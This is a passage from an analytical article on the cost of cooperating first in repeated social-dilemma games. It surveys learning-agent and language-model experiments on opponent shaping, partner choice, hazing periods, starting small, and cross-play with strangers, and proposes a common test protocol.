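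Slow learners played a similar role in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. This held across different population sizes and benefit-to-cost ratios, and the boundary between cooperation and defection was sharper in larger populations.

Baker's method worked less well beyond the two-player game. When three agents took turns and could watch each other play, they cooperated more with a partner that had treated them well than with a constant defector. The difference was at most 60 percentage points, though, and it varied between runs. In Cleanup and Harvest, the agents earned far more than selfish ones, but random concern for others was enough to produce that gain, and the uncertainty made no difference.

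### Exploitation, the choice of partners and small games

Agents trained this way learn to exploit before they learn to cooperate, and they can still exploit afterwards. In CleanUp-lite, the two-player cleaning game, Meulemans and colleagues' agents shared the cleaning fairly evenly with each other but got naive partners to do more than their share. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura et al. (2026) adapted shaping to language-model agents, which steered other learners into exploitable positions in the prisoner's dilemma and towards joint gains in a stag hunt.

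The exploited partner can still gain. It earns 2.25 points in the extortion example, where two naive learners would end up with 1 each, and naive learners in CleanUp-lite earned more with Meulemans and colleagues' agents than with agents trained by other methods. This is a sound defence of exploitation when the alternative is mutual defection, but a weaker one when the alternative is position three, where naive learners paired with Reciprocators earned almost as much as full cooperators. Selfish agents can discover reciprocity through exploitation, but agents that already reciprocate don't need to exploit their partners.

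The dependence on the partner pool is harder to answer. Against any mix of constant cooperators and constant defectors, the best reply would always be to defect, and an agent would learn nothing about reciprocity. Some partners have to respond to what the agent does. They also have to cooperate before the agent does, and in these experiments they do so because a random policy cooperates about half the time. So the designer still supplies the first cooperative act by choosing who the agent trains with. This interferes much less than scripting an opening move, and it doesn't require defining cooperation. But Weis and colleagues report only one mixture, half learners and half random strategies, so it is unclear how far the balance could shift before the agents went back to defecting.

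Most of the evidence also comes from small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a large share of random memory-one strategies react to their partner in some way. In a grid world, a policy that moves at random rarely cleans a river or leaves a coin for someone else, and even more rarely does so in response to another player's actions. Meulemans and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in CleanUp-lite, where naive learners that started from scratch learned too slowly to be useful, so they started the naive learners as copies of the trained agents.

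Weis and colleagues' games always lasted 100 rounds, which they say is enough to approximate an endless game for the small networks they used. A more capable network could learn to count the rounds and defect near the end, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate the same way, since these models already adapt in context and train on varied data. But a fixed number of rounds might be a worse approximation of an endless game for such models.

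Researchers have begun to test shaping in larger games than these. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque et al. (2026) applied a method called Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of investment decisions, and report better collective outcomes. They argue that the method favours socially beneficial equilibria because it biases learning towards cooperation. Their result is evidence that shaping can work in a richer environment, but they did not test whether a varied pool of unlabelled partners would be enough there.

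## What going first costs when partners may never reciprocate

In all four positions, some agent cooperates before its partner does. How much and how often that agent loses if the partner never reciprocates depends on the position. Tit-for-tat loses only one point to a defector in a long game with one partner, which hardly matters, but when partners change frequently, the same opening move can lose nearly a point every round.

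### How likely a reciprocator has to be

Suppose an agent's partner plays tit-for-tat with probability π and otherwise always defects. (The calculations in this section are worked examples at the standard payoffs unless a source is named.) With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that plays tit-for-tat itself earns 30 from a tit-for-tat partner and 9 from a defector. An agent that always defects earns 14 and 10. Opening with C is therefore better when

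30π + 9(1 − π) > 14π + 10(1 − π),

which simplifies to 16π > 1 − π. A chance of 1 in 17 that the partner plays tit-for-tat is enough.

In a shorter relationship, the agent must be more confident that its partner will reciprocate for going first to be worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.6, the four totals become 7.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 2.5. The agent still risks 1 point but can now gain only 1, so π must exceed 1/2. For any discount factor δ above 1/2, the threshold for π is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

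Always defecting is a weak alternative, though. An agent can instead defect first and cooperate from round 2 if the partner opened with C, as tit-for-tat does. This plan earns 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3 from a tit-for-tat partner and the full 10 from a defector. Opening with C earns 0.7 more than this plan if the partner reciprocates and 1 less if it doesn't, so it is better only when π exceeds 1/1.7, or about 59 per cent.

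| Discount factor | Average rounds, if δ is the chance of another round | π needed to beat always defecting | π needed to beat defecting first and then adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.9% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 27% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% | Never enough |
| 0.5 | 2 | Never enough | Never enough |

Patience barely helps in the last column, because the agent loses less than 1 point by looking first against tit-for-tat, however long the game lasts. The 1 in 17 threshold is for agents that can't adapt.

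Watching a partner before cooperating fails if the partner is a waiter, because only an unprompted C distinguishes a waiter from a defector. The trial that risks least is to play C once, then D while watching for the partner's reply. If the reply is C, the agent cooperates from round 3, and both cooperate from round 4. The trial earns about 26.4 from a waiter and 9 from a defector, compared with 10 from either if the agent never tries. It is worthwhile if at least 5.8 per cent of partners, or about 1 in 17, are waiters.

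### A cost per partner and a cost per round

Against constant defectors, tit-for-tat pays for its first offer once per partner, while generous tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators keep paying every round.

Position one's punishing agents are more like the second group than they seem. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat offers cooperation again after every punishment, so with two steps of punishment per defection, it repeatedly plays C, D, D against a constant defector and loses a point every third step. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 has the same average loss. Plain tit-for-tat avoids this recurring loss only because it would wait forever for its partner to cooperate first.

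Changing partners turns a one-time loss into a recurring one. A tit-for-tat agent that meets a new defector every L rounds, and has no record of any of them, loses an average of 1/L points a round. With L = 10, that equals the long-run loss of generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1. With L = 1, the agent never gets to retaliate, so it does as badly as an unconditional cooperator.

A defector that meets a series of tit-for-tat players averages 1 + 4/L points a round, which exceeds the 3 points of mutual cooperation when L is below 2. If the defector can choose when to leave, it will leave each partner after one round and earn 5 points every time. So an agent that is robust in a fixed pair can be very profitable to exploit when partners change.

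### Agents that can leave and meet strangers

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) tested what learning agents do in such a crowd. Twenty Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs in episodes of 20 rounds. After each round, either partner could leave, and the program then randomly re-paired all the unpaired agents. Agents knew nothing about a new partner. Each agent learned one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds, and also learned when to leave.

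Within 100 episodes, the agents had learned to defect on strangers. They never unlearned it. What changed, over millions of episodes, was everything after the first round:

1. Early on, agents learned to stay after the first round, or to stay only with partners that had defected and leave those that had cooperated. An agent of the second kind takes its 5 points from a cooperator and goes before the partner can retaliate.
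2. Between about 10,000 and 100,000 episodes, leaving defectors and staying with cooperators became the main rule for later rounds.
3. Only then did cooperation take over in later rounds, through a mix of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation.

Mutual cooperation reached about 75 per cent of outcomes and stayed there. When Russell and colleagues removed the option to leave and assigned agents new partners at random, the agents quickly learned to defect.

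Cooperation survived because an agent that exploited its partner and lost it had to start again with a stranger who would almost certainly defect, which made a cooperative partner worth keeping. Russell and colleagues call these opening defections a "hazing period", during which every new pair forgoes cooperation. About a quarter of agents were still changing partners after each round, which probably accounts for much of the 25 per cent shortfall in cooperation.

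It's less obvious why nobody learned to open with C. If an agent plans to cooperate from round 2 anyway, opening with C instead of D loses it 1 point when its partner will cooperate from round 2 regardless, and gains it 2 points when its partner will copy. That would favour C once more than a third of partners were copiers. But a partner that leaves cooperators changes the calculation, because it accepts the opening C and never cooperates in return.

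The deadlock also reappears in round 2. Two agents that defect on strangers and then play tit-for-tat are waiters, and they will keep defecting until one leaves or plays C by chance. An unconditional cooperator can get such a partner to cooperate, but it must accept being exploited in round 2 to receive the partner's C in round 3. If it leaves all defectors, it leaves one round too early to receive that C. The policy labels record only which action an agent values more, and the agents chose partly at random, so some pairs would have escaped the deadlock by chance.

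Agents did worse with more flexible policies. When Russell and colleagues let them learn a separate policy for the second round as well, most defected for two rounds before cooperating, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60 per cent.

### How much of a record is enough

In an earlier version of this experiment, agents could see the last move a new partner had made against someone else. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that cooperation came to prevail there too, again with tit-for-tat and a rule of leaving defectors. Because the last move is visible, a defector can't hide its last defection by changing partners, and an agent doesn't have to treat every newcomer as an average member of the population.

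A complete record is unnecessary. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 learners that chose their partners by name, with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. Agents that remembered only what others had last done to them failed to sustain cooperation. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent when only the agent that made the choice learned from it, and rose above 40 per cent when the chosen partner learned too.

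Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both players' moves. Mutual cooperation rose above 90 per cent. In a population of 50, it was about 85 per cent with one observer and above 90 per cent with two.

With only their own experience, agents chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode and mostly stuck with those they knew, which left them exposed when a familiar partner changed its policy. With observers, they chose an average of 4.26. Tit-for-tat agents also received many more offers, and their retaliation made defection unprofitable.

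Observers only encourage cooperation they can see. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models organisms that can replace their partners. These organisms help more when a third party is watching, but they give less of the anonymous help that keeps a partner in good condition, because a replaceable partner's welfare matters less to them. Partner choice does more good in this model when interactions are short. Turnover has the opposite effect on a tit-for-tat player among strangers, and the difference is due to the observers.

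### Restarts and the length of hazing

In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini also worked out how long a hazing period has to be. Each player follows a fixed sequence of moves, such as D, D and then C forever. If their moves ever differ, both players go back to the start of their sequences, which represents losing a partner and starting again with another.

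A player that defects during the cooperative part gains T − R once, but then has to repeat the opening defections and loses R − P in each of those rounds. For very patient players, the number of opening defections must therefore exceed (T − R)/(R − P). At the standard payoffs this ratio is 1, so the shortest stable sequence has two opening defections. If T were 4, one would be enough.

At a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of hazing are still enough, and a pair that follows the sequence earns 26.2 instead of 30. At 0.6, three rounds are needed, and the pair earns 3.6, not much above the 2.5 from permanent defection. At 0.5 or below, no hazing period is long enough.

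Both players switch to C in the same round, so neither goes first. This requires them to follow the same sequence, which the analysis achieves by letting successful sequences spread through a very large population. In simulations, the populations tended to settle on more hazing than necessary. A sequence that cooperates as early as possible does well when paired with itself, but each of the many sequences that defect a little longer exploits it. As the permitted length grew, populations became less likely to settle on the best sequence.

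Restarts also bring back the recurring loss. Against a constant defector, a player with two rounds of hazing repeats D, D, C, because each restart erases what it has learned. It averages 2/3 of a point a round and the defector averages 7/3, the same averages as with generous tit-for-tat at q = 1/3. Longer hazing reduces the loss but delays cooperation with everybody else.

Russell and colleagues added a probability ε that a pair restarts even though its moves agree, so some relationships end through nobody's fault. No matter how patient the players are or how long the hazing lasts, cooperation can be stable only if ε is below (R − P)/(T − P). At the standard payoffs this is 1/2, so relationships must last more than two rounds on average, the same limit as in the table of beliefs.

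### Starting small

Hazing protects an agent by offering nothing at first, but an agent can instead offer a little. If the first round is worth a tenth of the usual payoffs and later rounds are worth the full amount, a tit-for-tat player loses only 0.1 points to a constant defector. At a discount factor of 0.9, the probability it must assign to its partner reciprocating for tit-for-tat to beat always defecting then falls from 1 in 17 to 1 in 179.

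A small first step works against a defector that doesn't plan. A partner that plans cooperates in the low-stakes round and defects in the high-stakes one, so the small step only postpones the loss. Against tit-for-tat, this strategy earns the partner a total of 12.9, compared with 9.5 for defecting at once.

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a partnership in which each side is unsure of the other and the stakes change over time. "Good" types can sustain cooperation, while "bad" types will eventually betray. Hua and Watson (2022) explain in *Starting small in project choice* that low stakes early on lead bad types to reveal themselves while betrayal does little damage, but a bad type prefers to wait if the stakes are about to rise quickly.

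A simple version shows how slowly the stakes must rise. Let betrayal end the relationship, with nothing for either side afterwards. A partner with discount factor d gets 5s by betraying now at stake s. By cooperating now and betraying next round at stake s′, it gets 3s + 5ds′. It betrays now if

s′/s < 0.4/d.

Partners with d above 0.4 have no reason to betray at constant stakes, so they are the good types. Every bad type betrays at once if the stakes grow slowly enough. For this to happen, the stakes can nearly double each round when d = 0.2, but can grow by only about 14 per cent when d = 0.35.

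This caution reduces the payoff when both partners are good types. If they start at a tenth of full stakes and have a discount factor of 0.9, they lose about 6.8 of a possible 30 points when the stakes double each round, and about 18.6 when the stakes grow by 14 per cent each round. Screening out partners that are almost patient enough to cooperate can use up most of the gains from cooperation.

Watson's follow-up, *Starting Small and Commitment*, shows that cooperation between good types is viable however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the equilibria that are best for the partners, good and bad types separate quickly. The main objection to both models, which Hua and Watson raise themselves, is that the stakes follow a schedule set outside the game. The partners supposedly agree on this schedule, but the game doesn't include the agreement, which is much of the problem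 for two agents that are each waiting for the other to move.

In Hua and Watson's model, one player, the principal, chooses the stakes in every period instead of following an outside schedule, and only the other player can betray. The stakes still start small and rise gradually to their maximum. Because the model assigns the principal to go first, it fits a manager and a new employee better than two copies of the same agent.

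They also describe a model by Ghosh and Ray (1996) that resembles the crowd of strangers above. Some members of a community are too short-sighted to reciprocate, anyone can leave a partner, and nobody has records. Members cooperate less in the first period with a new partner, which drives out the short-sighted and leaves others worse off if they cheat and move on. Hazing is the extreme case, in which members don't cooperate at all in the first period.

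Biologists have a version without a schedule, called raise-the-stakes. A player gives a small amount at the first meeting and gives more whenever the partner has matched it. Two such players can't deadlock because the first gift is unconditional. They move towards full cooperation much as Wang and colleagues' agents did in position two.

When gifts can vary in size, a partner can cheat by giving slightly less than it receives, which a simple choice between C and D does not allow. If a partner always gives 5 per cent less and the agent matches it, the gifts fall by half in about 14 exchanges. If the agent tolerates the shortfall, it gives more than it receives every round. A partner can also exploit the agent while the gifts are still growing. According to *The Robustness of the 'Raise-The-Stakes' Strategy*, earlier studies found that people do raise the stakes but begin with a moderate gift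 instead of a minimal one. A cheater can take more from this larger first gift, particularly where noise makes cheating hard to distinguish from an accident.

### How to measure which cost applies

Two measurements would settle which kind of cost matters in a given setting. The first is how an agent's loss to a constant defector grows with time. Play the agent against one defector for games of several lengths, subtract its total from what mutual defection would have paid, and fit a line,

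loss = a + b × number of rounds.

Here a is the loss per partner and b is the loss per round. Without discounting, tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1 and a cooperative opening has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. A score from games of a single length can't separate a from b.

The second measurement is L, the average number of rounds before the agent faces a partner it has no information about. A known defector counts as new only if it returns unrecognised. The loss per round among defectors is a/L + b. For the generous player, the two terms are equal at L = 9. The designer gains more by making the first offer smaller or giving agents a record of their partners when L is below 9, and by making the agent forgive less when L is above 9.

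In a grid world, *a* may be far more than one point, since an agent might clean a river for many steps before it can tell whether anyone will help. *L* should also be based on the setting where the agent will be used. When agents train in fixed pairs, *L* equals the length of the episode, and an agent that looked safe in training could lose steadily once its partners are free to leave.

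## Whether cooperation between copies carries over to strangers

A partner that is willing to reciprocate can still cause trouble if it follows a different scheme. A stranger may make a different opening move, count different actions as defection, or punish for a different number of steps. Self-play never reveals these problems because two copies match on all three.

### What copies share

The opening is the simplest case. Tit-for-tat's perfect score with its copy gives no hint of how badly it does with a waiter.

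Once cooperation has broken down, the length of each agent's punishment affects how soon they cooperate again. Suppose two agents start punishing each other in the same step, and each responds only to defections that occur while it is cooperating. (This example and the next are worked examples, not published results.) If both punish for two steps, both cooperate from step 3 on. If one punishes for two steps and the other for three, the first cooperates in steps 3, 6 and 9 and the second in steps 4 and 8, but each time the other defects. They first cooperate together in step 12.

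Self-play can also make a scheme look worse than it is, because a difference between agents can help them cooperate. Copies whose punishments start out of step never cooperate at the same time. If one agent punishes for two steps and the other for three, they cooperate at the same time again within 12 steps, whatever the delay between their punishments.

### A harmless act that counts as a defection

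Suppose a strict agent in Coins makes the grim agent's mistake and treats an equally short route to a coin as a defection. It has learned to move sideways first, and it answers a defection by defecting for two rounds before it cooperates again. Its partner plays tit-for-tat, moves up or down first, and looks only at which coins the other player takes. Let each round be one coin per player, at the standard payoffs. Both agents cooperate with their own copies in every round, but together they do this:

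| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agent | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D |

In round 1 both players take only their own coins, but the tit-for-tat agent uses a route the strict agent doesn't accept, so the strict agent defects in rounds 2 and 3. The tit-for-tat agent copies those defections a round later. When the strict agent cooperates again in round 4, it meets a real defection, and the same happens every third round from then on. Each player averages 2 points a round instead of 3. The route matters only in round 1, since the cycle would continue even if the strict agent accepted both routes from round 2.

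Two strict agents can fail in a similar way. Neither route is better, so a second training run may produce the opposite habit. Two agents with opposite habits cooperate in one round out of three, both misjudge that round, and they average 1.67 points.

Judging a partner by its gains, as approximate Markov tit-for-tat does, would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help agents that disagree about what is fair, like those in Stastny and colleagues' work.

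### Learning methods that meet each other

The widest test of strangers so far is a tournament between nine learning methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Pairs played 50 matches of 20 rounds at the standard payoffs, and most of the agents could adapt between matches. The paper's own method, DUOS, learns its learning rule, a small network that takes the agent's experience after each match and determines how to change its policy. DUOS trained mainly with copies of itself and naive learners.

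| DUOS's partner | DUOS's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA, inferring its partner's policy | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 |
| SHAPER, which learns to influence naive learners | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| MFOS, using the history of play | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| MFOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Rebuilt version of Meulemans and colleagues' method | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| POLA, inferring its partner's policy | 1.28 | 1.48 |
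| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

The first row includes pairs of DUOS agents from separate training runs, which also learned to cooperate. DUOS averaged 1.93 with strangers, excluding the naive learner, which it exploited. Its gain over mutual defection with these strangers was about half its gain with other DUOS agents. A method can therefore pass a test across runs and still do badly with other methods.

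The other methods did no better. Among all 36 pairings of different methods, only three, all involving LOLA, gave both players at least 2 points a round, the midpoint between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Self-play scores also predicted tournament scores poorly. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.4, and the Reciprocator came second in self-play but seventh against strangers. The tournament score doesn't measure cooperation alone, since much of MFOS's score came from the 3.88 points a round it took from the naive learner.

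In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a naive learner and a Reciprocator cooperated almost fully, but in the tournament the Reciprocator averaged 1.08 and the naive learner 1.93. Lee and colleagues could reproduce the earlier cooperation with the released code but not with the published formula, so small details of the method seem to matter.

They had trouble with other methods too. Their version of Meulemans and colleagues' agent learned to shape naive learners, but training in a mixed population did not then lead it to cooperate, as it should have. They entered the agent trained only on naive learners, so its poor score is weak evidence about the mixed version. The failed reproduction is a bigger worry for position four than the score, although there is no released code to check it against.

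The tournament also included chicken, where two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight. A driver gets 4 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone, and 0 for a crash, the same order of payoffs as in the choice between leading and waiting. DUOS averaged 2.92 with its own kind, even though it had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. When it played MFOS, DUOS averaged 0.11 and MFOS 0.30. MFOS and SHAPER earned 0.06 and 0.26 against each other, in effect each waiting for the other to yield. Lee and colleagues suspect that these two had learned mainly to exploit, because they trained only against naive learners.

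### How language models open

Language models already have habits from their training text, which includes a great deal about tit-for-tat. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o never defected in the first round of a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the payoffs were flipped, it still opened with C, the usual label for cooperation, in 65 per cent of games when it reasoned first and in 30 per cent when it didn't. So it chose its opening move partly because it recognised the game.

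Gemini's explanation for one of its openings supports the same conclusion. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a match at the standard payoffs had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini's stated reasons for opening with C were that the match would last about four rounds and that C would help avoid a slide into mutual defection. Such a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, which is too short for opening with C to score better than defecting, however confident the player is in its partner.

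Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play each other and some fixed strategies for 10 rounds, with neutral names for the moves. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

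The clearest comparison of copies and strangers, in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), uses older open models: Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Games lasted 50 rounds at the standard payoffs, and in the main condition the models answered with one word.

| Pair | Rounds in which the larger models cooperated |
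|---|---|
| Two copies of any of the three larger models | 100% |
| Two different larger models | 100% |
| A larger model and the 8-billion Llama | About 6% at most |
| Two copies of a larger model, with the moves renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 36–52% |

The third row follows from the distance measure that the paper reports. The larger models' cooperation carried over perfectly to one another, even across two companies, but it depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Although the models were different, they shared a convention, probably from similar training text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also weakened cooperation, and two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama then defected almost all the time.

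When paired with the 8-billion-parameter model, which nearly always defects, the larger models stopped cooperating after at most about three rounds of offers. Stopping this early protects them well against a defector, but the result doesn't show whether they would have given up too soon on a partner that was only waiting.

### Waiting partners and recovery

None of these experiments used waiting tit-for-tat as a partner, but the way the models respond to defection suggests how they would play against it. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared agents' moves with a library of known strategies, in a game where moves sometimes went wrong by accident. Neutral agents that could not exchange messages behaved most like harsh versions of tit-for-tat, such as two-tits-for-tat, which answers each defection with two of its own.

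Against a waiter, two-tits-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then defects. The waiter copies that cooperation in round 2, but two-tits-for-tat is already punishing it, and from round 3 both defect forever. A player that never forgives a single defection gets the same result. GPT-4 tended to be this unforgiving, according to earlier research summarised in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). A model that keeps cooperating after a betrayal, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, would get a waiter to cooperate by round 2.

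Real models are less rigid than these strategies, so they sometimes recover. In *Multi-Level Analysis*, a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 when it could exchange them. If two such agents chose independently, it would take about 6 rounds without messages, or 2.6 with them, for at least one to offer cooperation. With messages, their play also resembled more forgiving strategies, including OmegaTitForTat, which stops an alternation by cooperating twice.

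Messages help only if they change what the agents do next. In one condition of *From Apology to Action* (2026), two Mistral agents without memory both defected in all 30 trials, even though both had apologised. With a memory of one round, both agents cooperated in 103 of 480 trials, but almost always right after they had already cooperated with each other, so a pair like this can sustain cooperation but can't reliably restart it.

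### What reinforcement learning does to these habits

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes a cooperative habit acquired in pretraining, so the habit can't be relied on to solve the problem of the first move. They trained small models from several families by self-play in a 10-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and the moves labelled A and B. Every model initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but its earnings gradually fell to that level.

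They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that Duque et al. applied to investment decisions. An action's advantage is how much better the return was than expected. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

own advantage now + β × γ × (partner's advantage now) × (discounted sum of own past advantages),

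where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ is the discount factor. If recent play has gone well for the agent, the extra term strengthens actions that help the partner. If it has gone badly, the term strengthens actions that harm the partner. The agent needs to know its partner's advantages in training but not afterwards. It also played half its training games against earlier versions of itself.

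Agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points with their copies, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. They cooperated in the first round, and against a constant defector they lost only that round. When Piche and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained new selfish learners against them, the learners came to cooperate.

This is good evidence for robustness, but it doesn't test strangers of the same kind. The agents from each of the eight training runs met learned partners only from the matching run. In the two negotiation games that Piche and colleagues also used, two of the eight runs ended at the payoffs for constant defection, so pairing agents within a run gives six working pairs out of eight. Of the 28 possible pairs from different runs, only the 15 that combine two good runs would work, even if all six good runs had learned compatible conventions. Lee and colleagues also tried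 six times to reproduce Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma result with small networks, and failed each time.

Models that haven't had this training can be easy to exploit. In one of the negotiation games, the rules of rock-paper-scissors determine which player values the coins more. A selfish learner trained against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to tell it that scissors beats rock and to claim the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted. In the experiments by Segura et al., a selfish learner exploited by a language model trained to shape it received an average reward of 0.1, less than it would have received from mutual defection.

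### When most partners will be copies

Self-play is a relevant test for a widely used system because many of the agents it meets will be copies, but how relevant depends on their share. Suppose scheme A averages 3 points with copies and 1.5 with strangers, and scheme B averages 2.7 and 2.3. Scheme A is better overall only if copies make up more than 8/11 of its partners, about 73 per cent.

Two things weaken the reply. First, copies in use are rarely exact, since their owners give them different instructions, memories and further training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that changing labels or asking for reasoning was enough to replace full cooperation with much less reliable cooperation. Second, when most agents are copies, a trick that works on one works on nearly all of them, so an exploiter has more reason to look for such a trick.

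Self-play is still worth running first, because an agent that can't cooperate with its copy probably can't cooperate with strangers either. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) uses self-play this way in games where the players fully share the same goals. Its instructions describe the self-play score as "a useful competence diagnostic", while the target is the score with independently made partners.

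### A common test for the four positions

No published experiment compares all four positions against the same partners. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has the closest design for language models. It tests four models against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and a matched copy, with 30 runs of 10 rounds per condition at the standard payoffs. A test of who cooperates first also needs a partner that waits for the other to cooperate, a partner that learns, and a stranger.

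The tested agent's weights should be frozen, though it can still remember the current game. It would play with these five partners:

| Partner | What to report | Position most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Time to lasting cooperation | Three, if nobody has a reason to lead |
| Always-defect | Loss per partner, loss per round, and the defector's average | Two, which keeps making offers |
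| Waiting tit-for-tat | Time to lasting cooperation, and points lost before it | One, if the agent punishes quickly |
| Naive learner | Games until lasting cooperation, and both players' averages | Four, which may exploit the learner |
| Agent of another scheme | Time to lasting cooperation, and both players' averages | Any |

Cooperation could count as lasting if both players cooperate in at least 19 of 20 consecutive rounds, with the first of those rounds as its start. Each pair should play from a fresh start and again after 20 scripted rounds of mutual defection, because a cooperative opening helps only in the first case. The game should end at random so that no agent can defect in a known last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Language models should see neutral labels for the moves.

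Freezing agents' policies during the test would be unfair to some schemes. DUOS got a naive learner to cooperate in 93 per cent of rounds by changing its own policy from match to match. When Lee and colleagues replayed the same games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14 per cent. Agents that normally keep learning should therefore be tested again with learning switched on, and the two results should be kept separate.

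A test of whether cooperation carries over to strangers should use the same version of an agent against its copy and against everyone else. Morri and colleagues tested copies that always cooperated, but gave selfish learners a partner that could punish. Researchers should take the stranger from another group's code and choose it only after training ends. Waiting tit-for-tat is a less surprising partner for agents trained by Weis and colleagues than for some others, because it lies at the edge of the range of random strategies used in their training.

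Hand-written strategies such as the leader and generous tit-for-tat can serve as benchmarks. From a fresh start with a waiter, the leader reaches lasting cooperation in round 2, while generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 takes until round 6 on average. After scripted mutual defection, generous tit-for-tat does better, because two generous players return to cooperation, while two leaders that have gone back to copying each other keep defecting.
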